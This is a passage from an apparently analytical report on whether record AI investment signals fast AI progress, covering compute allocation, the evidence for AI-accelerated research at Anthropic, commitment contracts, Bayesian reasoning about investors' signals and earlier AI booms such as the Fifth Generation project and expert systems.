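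OpenAI divided its compute spending about evenly between research and inference in 2025. No other frontier developer has published a comparable split, but Anthropic has begun to release some figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, about 12% of its research compute went to research led by AI and about 6% to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These are shares of research compute only, so they don't show how much of Anthropic's total compute went to customers.

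The split can also change after a company has bought the chips. In an interview summarized in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's finance chief said the company moves its work between Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, and uses the same machines to develop models, speed up its own staff and serve customers. Rapid sales growth can therefore take chips away from research in the short run, even though the revenue pays for more chips later. Outsiders who see only the size of an order cannot tell how much research it will support.

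Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It estimates that the world then had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, assuming that chips go into service three months after they are sold. OpenAI had about 1.7 million of them, Anthropic probably more than one million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's total, but Google said that about half of its machine learning compute went to its cloud division, and Meta used many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for users. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, and they are most uncertain for Google and Meta.

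By these rough estimates, frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute. If they all divided their compute as OpenAI did, less than a quarter of the world's total went to research. If final training runs used about 4% of each developer's compute, they accounted for around 2% of the world's total. The rest still matters for progress, because experiments produce better methods and revenue from customers pays for research. But a large increase in capital spending could go mostly to chatbots, advertising and cloud services, with a much smaller increase in research.

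### Why better methods also cost money

Many of the best models did not need enormous training runs, according to Kaplan, who attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because researchers use compute to find better algorithms.

Algorithmic progress works like a multiplier on training compute. If *C* is the compute a developer actually uses and *A* is the gain in efficiency over some earlier set of methods, the model performs as if the developer had used

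effective compute = *A* × *C*

with the earlier methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that *A* grows about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 with the methods of two years ago. Its training run would cost about $6 billion at today's rent, instead of $160 to $180 million.

The sixfold rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that some estimates of algorithmic progress could change by nearly a factor of ten. Part of the gain may come from better training data, which can itself be expensive, and part comes from methods that work much better at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced.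 The Transformer was about six times as efficient in experiments with about 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient with 10^17. Researchers extrapolated the advantage to about 91 times at the scale of the first Transformer models in 2017. A developer with little compute would have gained far less from the Transformer and might not have noticed how good it was.

Algorithmic progress also depends on money because it requires experiments. Researchers usually cannot tell from theory which changes will improve a model, so they train many small models and compare them. They then have to repeat the promising tests on larger models, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Researchers with less compute have to test fewer ideas or rely on smaller tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats this as a serious handicap for Chinese developers and for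 developers that publish their models' weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a simple formula for the combination of people and machines, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adopts:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work by AI as well as by people. Doubling research compute alone makes progress 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Doubling labor alone makes it about 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. To double the speed with compute alone, a developer would need 4.7 times as much compute. The exponents are assumptions, but the formula is consistent with most accounts of AI research, in which extra compute helps, though less when nobody has the time to use it well.

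Algorithmic progress therefore cannot be treated as a source of improvement separate from spending. Even if better methods explained 80% of recent gains, we would still need to know how much the experiments behind those methods cost.

### Is AI making the research faster?

If AI can do research, a given sum of money might buy faster progress than it did before. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR did the study. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This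 judgment applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result.

Much of the public evidence is a trend in test scores. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's analysis of scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. According to Lorica, including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR's staff said that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

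METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which fits Kaplan's figures. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI assistance. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but with AI assistance they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR gave the polls little weight.

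Greenblatt's formula suggests why it was right to do so. If research labor really became 12 times as productive while research compute stayed the same, progress would be almost four times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress would require labor to become only about 3.5 times as productive. Employees may be counting work that adds little to the research, or forgetting the time they spend waiting for experiments to finish.

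There are good reasons to doubt METR's explanation even if the acceleration is real. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores show a similar change, with the rate of improvement roughly doubling in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. AI agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's scores show no such change until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit a year later. In that case the faster pace could continue for a while, but there would be no reason to expect AI assistance to keep increasing it.

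Tadepalli accepts that AI has helped, but thinks METR's 80% is too high. When AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for the additional experiments. If labor and compute both double, progress doubles, and under the formula nearly half of the increase comes from the compute. Tadepalli therefore reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the question, because research compute also includes all the experiments.

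Anthropic has not published how much its research compute grew, but its total spending fits Tadepalli's argument. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, traces the company's spending on compute and infrastructure from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months, but spending reportedly more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, from about $3 billion to $9.9 billion. Higher prices account for some of that increase, and customers used some of the new capacity. Tadepalli's explanation is plausible but unproven, and it gives money a larger role in the acceleration than METR's does.

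Readers cannot check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors. The redacted evidence might favor either side. METR also worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, according to Brinsa, it conceded that AI might have, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

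Some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, since the scores, the interviews and the company's own estimates all support it. The size of the acceleration and AI's role in it are much less certain. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. The study covers only one company. If METR is right, the same money now buys more progress than past ratios of spending to progress would predict.

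### Which years can today's spending affect?

Turning money into compute takes time, and larger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimated the delay for each of the main constraints on a growing developer. The amounts in the table show how much a developer is investing in compute when each constraint begins to matter, not the price of the building or factory. The last column adds Epoch AI's delays to the present date to show when the new capacity would be ready.

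| What the developer needs | Developer's investment in compute | Delay | Ready if the project starts in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none | at once |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months | mid-2027 |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years | late 2027 to late 2028 |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | late 2028 to late 2029 |
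| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years | late 2028 |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | late 2030 to late 2031 |

Renting chips is quick because they already exist, and cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds of them for a few weeks at short notice. Buying tens of thousands means negotiating and waiting in the manufacturer's queue. Upgrading or building chip factories takes longest. The specialized machines needed for an upgrade take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and engineers then have to install them and reduce the number of faulty chips. A new factory takes about two and a half to three years to build in the United States, and permits and preparation can add more time.

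These are typical delays, but individual projects vary widely. xAI finished the first part of its Colossus data center in Memphis in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion, which is several times larger, will probably take four to five years. Developers can also start using the first buildings at a large site before the rest are complete.

Renting chips gets compute to a single developer quickly, but it doesn't usually increase the industry's total, because the chips come from some other use. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic gained compute almost immediately, all of it given up by xAI. Such deals can speed up the leading developer and slow down a rival without any new capex.

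New hardware takes time to improve AI models. Installation takes weeks to months. Researchers then need time for experiments, the largest final training runs take months, and testing follows. A server that Alphabet buys in December 2026 might start work in early 2027 and contribute to models released from late 2027 onward. With a six-year life, it would still be running at the end of 2032, though newer chips would probably have taken over the most demanding work.

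Money spent on data centers takes longer to affect AI capability. In 2028 or 2029, a building that a company starts now will mostly hold chips it has not yet bought. Construction makes later progress possible, but it has no effect on capability until the company also pays for the chips, and the company could still change its mind and leave the building empty. An order for a new chip factory can affect capability only at the very end of a five-year forecast.

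The best models of 2026 therefore use compute bought mostly in 2025 or earlier, and the record capital spending of 2026 will have its main effect between 2027 and 2029. Comparing this year's spending with this year's progress is therefore misleading. A fall in spending in 2027 would likewise hardly affect that year's models, because the chips would already be running.

Frontier developers can also grow by taking a larger share of existing compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, Epoch AI calculates that a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Their research can therefore grow faster than the industry's capex for the next few years. As their share nears 100%, their growth will increasingly depend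 on how fast the industry can add compute, which is one reason some forecasters expect a slowdown around the end of the decade.

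## What does a decision to invest reveal about what the investor expects?

A company that starts building a very large data center now will probably not open all of it until late 2028 or 2029. It has to decide how much to spend before anyone knows what AI models will be able to do by then, or how many people will pay to use them. The decision therefore depends on a forecast, which outsiders can't see but can try to infer from the spending.

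The argument for treating AI investment as a sign of fast progress has four premises: investors know things that outsiders don't; they risk their own money, so they have good reason to be careful; they would not risk so much unless they expected very large gains; and gains that large would require AI to become much more capable within a few years. If all four were true, record spending would be strong evidence that well-informed people expect fast progress. The first two are partly true, and the last two are weaker than they sound.

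### What investors know

Frontier developers have private knowledge because they test models months before releasing them and see which experiments worked. Anthropic thought some of this knowledge valuable enough to redact from METR's study.

But this knowledge doesn't reach very far ahead. A developer can test the model it plans to release next spring, but not one it will train in 2028. To plan data centers that will open in two or three years, insiders have to extrapolate from trends much as outsiders do, though with better data. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave roughly even odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years, and odds of 95% or more that it would arrive within ten. He was less sure when trillions of dollars in revenue would follow, which an investor also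 needs to know, and said it could take another one, two or even five years.

Many investors know less than Amodei. Alphabet and Meta have large AI labs, but Amazon and Microsoft get much of their information from customers' orders. Those orders are better evidence of demand than of what unreleased models can do. Lenders and venture funds depend heavily on what a company chooses to show them. Spending by investors who are further from the research can reveal less about it.

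### Whose money is at risk

Alphabet's operations no longer bring in enough cash to cover its capital expenditure. In the third quarter of 2026, capital expenditure was 121% of operating cash flow, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter shows that it had already raised about $50 billion in June by selling common and preferred shares, including $10 billion of common stock to an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway. The same filing shows that the company spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026.

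Ending the buybacks is a sacrifice for existing shareholders, so it is fair evidence that Alphabet's managers prefer AI to other uses of the money. The share sales are weaker evidence, because the new shareholders take on part of the risk. Managers who were certain that AI would multiply the company's profits would rather borrow, since lenders don't get a share of the gains.

Anthropic's suppliers carry some of its risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for chips designed by Google. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from sales of these chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30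 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google has made similar promises about the rent on the data centers.

The largest part of the Broadcom-protected chip debt pays 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion of unprotected debt pays 8.5%. Unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so the protection accounts for at most 2.75 percentage points of interest. The unprotected lenders supplied only 13% of the money for the chips, but they had the most reason to study Anthropic closely.

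Even so, the lenders didn't need to expect much better AI. A lender receives the same interest whether Anthropic does fairly well or transforms the economy. Suppose a lender could earn 5.75% elsewhere and would lose everything if Anthropic failed. A one-year loan at 8.5% is worth making only if the chance of failure is below about 2.5%. The lender therefore has to be very confident that Anthropic will do at least modestly well, whereas someone who buys shares may accept a high risk of loss for a small chance of an enormous gain.

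Amazon can profit from Anthropic as a supplier as well as a shareholder. By the figures in Fortune (2026), Amazon has invested or promised up to about $33 billion since 2023. A 30% profit on the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend on Amazon's cloud services would also be $33 billion. Amazon could therefore recover its investment without any gain on the shares, provided Anthropic stayed in business and kept paying.

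### How confident an investor has to be

Suppose a company can bet $200 billion, about what Alphabet plans to spend this year, on a project that will bring in $2 trillion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the probability of success is 10%, the expected payoff is $200 billion, which equals the cost. A company could therefore make this bet while believing that failure was nearly nine times as likely as success.

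A company that doesn't invest might also lose $1 trillion if the technology succeeds, because rivals would take over its existing business. Success would then leave a company that invested $3 trillion better off than if it had stayed out, since it would gain $2 trillion and avoid the $1 trillion loss. The break-even probability falls to $200 billion/$3 trillion, or 6.7%.

The equipment may also keep some value if the bet fails, because the company can rent it out for ordinary computing. If *C* is the cost, *G* the payoff, *L* the loss from staying out and *S* the value that remains after a failure, then

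break-even probability = (*C* − *S*) / (*G* + *L* − *S*)

With *S* at $100 billion, the required chance of success is only 3.4%. A delay in the payoff raises the required chance. If the $2 trillion arrived after five years and the company wanted a return of 10% a year, the payoff would be worth about $1.24 trillion today, and the original bet would need a 16% chance of success. All of these amounts are invented, but none of the required chances is close to 50%.

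Executives often justify their spending by comparing the risk of investing too little with the risk of investing too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in building as if superintelligence would take five years when it might be possible in three. An executive who thought fast progress had a 15% chance could make the same argument as one who thought it had an 80% chance.

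Spending can also understate what a company expects, because buying for growth that doesn't come could bankrupt it. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Companies have to reserve data centers one to two years ahead, so Anthropic would have had to order $1 trillion a year of computing before knowing whether the growth would continue. Amodei said that if revenue were then only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

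Anthropic ordered much less computing capacity than chief executive Dario Amodei's view of the technology would justify. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a slow-growth case near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was running at $68 billion a year, nearly seven times the rate in January, and it was paying high prices for extra capacity at short notice.

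A company's budget depends on its wealth as well as its expectations. Alphabet can afford an investment that will probably fail. Anthropic has less money, so it may have to turn down an investment even if it would probably succeed.

### Other reasons to spend

In the calculations above, "success" means that the investment pays off, which could happen without fast progress if many more customers bought AI that was only slightly better than today's. Existing demand is the simplest explanation for the spending. Chittum reports that third-quarter revenue grew by 48% at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, and more than doubled at Google Cloud, and Microsoft says it still cannot meet demand. A company in that position would build more data centers even if it expected its models to stop improving.

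But Alphabet has promised to buy more than its customers have promised to buy from it. Rijo puts its revenue backlog, the value of signed contracts for services it has not yet delivered, at $567.7 billion and its purchase commitments at $924 billion. Alphabet also needs computers for search, YouTube and its own research, so the gap doesn't prove that it knows something its customers don't. A slowdown in orders lasting several quarters would provide a better test. If the companies with leading AI labs then kept raising their spending while the others cut theirs, the difference would be hard to attribute to demand and could reflect private knowledge of better models.

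Rivalry can raise spending even when every company has doubts. Amodei asked Patel whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more than buying $300 billion. Patel answered that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei granted that there would be "some gain", but pointed out that the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also had the impression that some other companies had not worked out the risks and were "just doing stuff because it sounds cool". Amodei competes with those companies, so his opinion is hardly neutral. If he is even partly right, though, companies are investing some very large sums without a careful forecast. We can tell rivalry from private knowledge by watching what a company does when its rivals cut back. A company that was spending mainly to keep up could cut back too, while one that had seen much better models in its own lab would have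 a chance to pull ahead.

In a herd, investors treat one another's decisions as information. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* how sensible people can all make the same mistake this way. Suppose investors decide one after another whether to back a technology that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time and sees earlier investors' decisions but not their clues. If the first two invest, the third should invest even with a bad clue, because two good clues outweigh one bad one. The fourth investor understands this, so learns nothing from the third and faces the same choice. From then on, everyone invests regardless of their own clues.

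If investors follow their own clue whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the crowd in this example ends up wrong about 16% of the time. A hundred investors in a row are no stronger evidence than the first two. The crowd is also fragile, because a little public bad news can outweigh the few clues that started it. Investors who were only following others would leave after a modest disappointment, but those who had seen strong unreleased models would have a reason to stay. Herding is a more plausible explanation for venture funds than for frontier developers, because developers can check their own models.

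Cheap finance can make poor projects look worthwhile, so the test of whether companies privately expect very large gains is whether they keep building when borrowing becomes more expensive. The debt behind Anthropic's program is not especially cheap. Epoch AI found that $3.2 billion of debt for one of the data centers pays 7.75%, even with Google's support. Suppliers' guarantees have made borrowing cheaper, but low interest rates alone cannot explain why anyone would build at these rates. A company with a high share price can also raise a lot of money by selling shares while giving up little ownership, so share sales may partly reflect other people's optimism.

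Finally, venture capital managers mostly invest other people's money. A typical contract pays them a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund and a fifth of any profit. Suppose a manager puts $1 billion of clients' money into a startup that has a 10% chance of returning $5 billion and otherwise returns nothing. On average, the deal returns $500 million, half of what the clients put in. The manager's share of the profit averages $80 million (10% of a fifth of $4 billion), leaving the clients with $420 million. The manager bears none of the losses. A bad record makes it harder to raise the next fund, which limits this behavior, but clients may more easily forgive a loss that every other fund shared than a failure to back OpenAI. If managers had favorable private knowledge, we would expect them to put much of their own savings into the same deals, on the same terms as their clients. We would likewise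 expect employees of frontier developers with such knowledge to keep their shares when they could sell.

### How far spending should move a forecast

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine these considerations. It starts with a prior, the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The theorem can be written as

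posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the posterior is the updated probability. The numbers that follow are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 30% chance, which is odds of 3 to 7. The forecaster thinks record investment has an 80% chance of happening if fast progress is coming, and a 50% chance if it isn't, because demand, rivalry and the other explanations could produce the record anyway. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. After the forecaster sees record investment, the odds become 3/7 × 1.6, or about 0.69, which is a probability of 41%.

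People disagree about what investment shows mostly because they disagree about how likely record spending would be without fast progress. The more good alternative explanations there are for the spending, the weaker it is as evidence of fast progress. If those explanations made record spending 70% likely even without fast progress, the posterior probability of fast progress would be only 33%. If they made it 20% likely, the posterior would be 63%.

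Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta shouldn't count as four independent pieces of evidence, because they watch one another, sell to some of the same customers and read the same research. Once one of them has set a record, the others are likely to follow whether or not fast progress is coming. If the first company multiplied the odds by 1.6 and each of the other three by only 1.1, the probability would be 48%. Treating all four as independent would multiply the odds by 1.6 four times, or by about 6.6, and raise the probability to 74%. Startup funding shouldn't count as a fifth independent signal either, since the same large companies supply part of it.

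There is also a risk of counting the spending twice. Many forecasts extend past trends in training compute or test scores, and those trends depended on rapidly growing budgets. Anyone who extends them is already assuming that the budgets will keep growing. Suppose a forecaster thought there was an 80% chance that spending would stay on trend, and gave fast progress a 35% chance if it did and a 10% chance if it didn't. The overall forecast would be

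0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%.

When the spending stays on trend, this forecaster should move from 30% to 35%. Raising the forecast to 41% would double-count some of the evidence, because only the part of the news that the forecaster didn't expect should change the forecast.

### What signed commitments add

Purchase commitments are better evidence of what a company expects than announced plans, because a company usually has to pay to get out of a commitment. How much better the evidence is depends on when the money is due and how easily the buyer can get out.

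Anthropic's commitments came to $895.4 billion in its November 2 filing and $900.9 billion in the November 10 version. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion of the later figure is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The remaining half falls outside the near term, with almost all of it due between 2031 and 2045, at an average of about $30 billion a year.

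At least $276.2 billion is owed to three cloud companies, as Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, explains.

| Cloud company | Minimum spending | Period | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
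| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only after a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

These are strict terms, so Anthropic must have expected to need the capacity. The growth they imply is less dramatic. In the third quarter, compute and infrastructure cost 58% of Anthropic's revenue. At that share, the commitments for the next 12 months would require revenue of about $122 billion, or 1.8 times the third-quarter rate. From then until the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year, which would require annual revenue of about $200 billion, or three times the third-quarter rate. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, and three more quarters of such growth would more than triple it.

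The contracts are thus consistent with fast progress but don't depend on it. Their total is also a minimum, since it leaves out an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of additional Google computing for 2028 to 2031, and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts. A company that plans around its 10th-percentile case should eventually buy more than it first committed to.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that customers' contracts for future services came to about $10.8 billion in June. Anthropic's own commitments are more than 80 times as large. These commitments are good evidence of how much demand Anthropic expects, but its customers have shown much less confidence.

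The same commitment can also appear in two companies' accounts. Amazon's cloud backlog was about $578 billion at the end of September, and the minimum commitment in Anthropic's contract equals about 19% of that. Citing both Anthropic's commitments and Amazon's backlog as signs of confidence partly counts one contract twice.

Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $811 billion at the end of June to $924 billion three months later. Of the June figure, $200.7 billion was due within a year, about as much as the company's capital spending budget for 2026. The commitments are mostly for computing equipment and inventory, along with content licenses and "take-or-pay" energy contracts, which require Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of energy even if it uses less. Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion of payments for other companies' data centers and power equipment. These guarantees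 would cost Alphabet a lot if the AI business did badly, so it must be fairly confident that those companies will survive.

When chips and electricity are scarce, a buyer may also sign early, reserving several years' supply before other buyers take it, even if it expects to use no more than before. Some of the $113 billion increase in three months may therefore reflect Alphabet signing contracts earlier rather than expecting to need more computing.

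### When forecasts of spending keep rising

An upward revision is better evidence than a high level of spending, because it shows that something changed. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) found that Wall Street analysts' average forecasts at the start of both 2024 and 2025 implied that the hyperscalers' capex would grow by about 20% that year. It grew by more than 50% both times, so the forecasts were at least a fifth too low. During the fall 2025 earnings season, the analysts raised their forecast for 2026 from $465 billion to $527 billion.

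Comparisons like these are fair only if the forecasts cover the same companies and count spending in the same way. The $527 billion forecast isn't directly comparable with the $720 to $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta now expect to spend in 2026, so the difference of about 40% doesn't show how much the forecast has risen. Goldman Sachs doesn't name the companies in its group. It puts their spending in the third quarter of 2025 at $106 billion, while Fitzgerald's figures imply about $114 billion for the four companies, so the two totals clearly measure different things.

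Fitzgerald's own record of company guidance is a better comparison because it follows the same four companies throughout. Their combined guidance for 2026 has risen roughly 14% since January, all of it by July.

When forecasts are wrong in the same direction year after year, readers should correct for it. Someone who had noticed that analysts' forecasts were too low in 2024 and 2025 would have expected them to raise their forecasts for 2026, and would have learned little when they did. The reason for the change also matters, because higher chip prices, like this year's, can raise a company's budget even if it buys no more computing.

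New orders can have the same effect. Alphabet raised its 2026 spending guidance by $20 billion between January and July. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai reported that its cloud backlog had nearly doubled in one quarter, to more than $460 billion. In March, during that same quarter, Anthropic signed the hosting contract that now commits it to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google. Much of the increase in Alphabet's budget may therefore reflect the expectations of one customer, Anthropic, in which Alphabet also owns a stake.

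## Did earlier waves of investment predict progress?

Because it is too early to check whether today's investors are right about 2028 or 2029, we look at four earlier waves of investment: the AI boom of the 1980s, IBM's Watson, self-driving cars, and the first big deals in deep learning. For each, we compare what people spent and promised with what had happened about five and ten years later.

### The Fifth Generation and expert systems

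In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "Fifth Generation" computers. The machines were meant to reason from stored facts, using many processors at once, and to take instructions in ordinary language. Japan aimed to make AI a reality by 1992, according to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis about the AI companies of the period.

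The project employed about 100 young engineers and cost ¥54.15 billion, which *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts to $416.54 million. The yen roughly doubled in value against the dollar during the project, so converting at the 1982 rate would give a much smaller figure.

Five years into Japan's Fifth Generation project, the engineers were still building experimental machines. The ministry unveiled a computer in 1988 and planned to have it on the market by 1991, but buyers in Japan and abroad ignored it, according to Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*. The project eventually produced five models of parallel computer, one with 512 processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum calls the system the fastest in the world for its kind of work. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June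 1992 New York Times article, which reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the government would give the software to anyone who wanted it.

Japan's Fifth Generation project struggled mainly because it had committed to specialized hardware and an unusual style of programming while the rest of the industry moved in another direction. Makers of general-purpose computers sold far more machines, so they could spend more on improving them, and their machines soon overtook the specialized ones. The project did train hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought its most valuable part was the plan itself, because it brought Japan's experts together to agree on where computing was going. That was a real benefit, but it would have disappointed anyone who had expected thinking machines.

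Other governments took Japan's plan as a threat. Britain started its own program, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on a Strategic Computing Initiative whose goals included self-driving military vehicles. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the campaign for American spending, had co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two companies that stood to gain from it. The American and British programs were therefore largely reactions to Japan's rather than separate signs that AI was close.

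Private money went mostly into expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying if-then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, wrote rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the expert about the mistakes. The best-known system was XCON, which started with 480 rules. The computer maker DEC used it to work out which parts each customer's order needed. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history of the period in Communications of the ACM, reports that DEC put its yearly savings from XCON and a companion program at over $40 million.

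*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) reports that estimates of investment for 1985 alone are typically around $1 billion, or about $3 billion in today's money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together now spend that much on capital expenditure in less than a day and a half.

The industry was in serious trouble within three years. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988) reported at the time that the four leading American software startups, known as the Gang of Four, all ran into losses and cut staff in 1987 and 1988. Business also worsened at Symbolics, then the biggest company in AI, which sold expensive workstations for running AI programs. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987.

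Expert systems were expensive mainly because people had to write and maintain the rules. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its systems, which few other companies could afford. The rules were hard to write and maintain partly because any two of them may conflict. 480 rules make about 115,000 pairs, and ten times as many rules make about a hundred times as many pairs. The programs were also unreliable on cases slightly outside their rules, and they often did only a small part of a professional's job. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which takes up little of a doctor's time.

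Companies kept buying AI after investors pulled out. The *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* found that sales by independent AI vendors more than doubled between 1988 and 1993, growing by about 15% a year or more. It estimated that 70 to 80% of Fortune 500 companies used AI to some degree. But the vendors as a group made no profit, and in 1993 only one of them had sales above $40 million. Expert systems were therefore a modest success by number of users, even though share prices suggested they had failed.

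The boom also funded the wrong method, rule-based programs. DARPA assumed that existing techniques would be ready for wide use once computers improved. Computers improved enormously, but the added speed did not make the rules any better. Neural networks, which learn from examples and now dominate AI, were out of fashion. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, on the grounds that no such program had met "with any degree of success".

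Some insiders were uneasy while AI was still attracting heavy investment. At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years, in which DARPA's vehicles failed to drive, Japan gave up, the startups went under and nobody could get money for AI. He called it unlikely, but much of it happened within that time.

### IBM Watson

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. It searched a large store of text for possible answers and estimated how likely each was to be right. In January 2014, IBM set up a $1 billion business unit to sell the technology. That month, The Wall Street Journal reported that IBM's chief executive, Ginni Rometty, had told colleagues she wanted Watson to bring in $10 billion a year within ten years.

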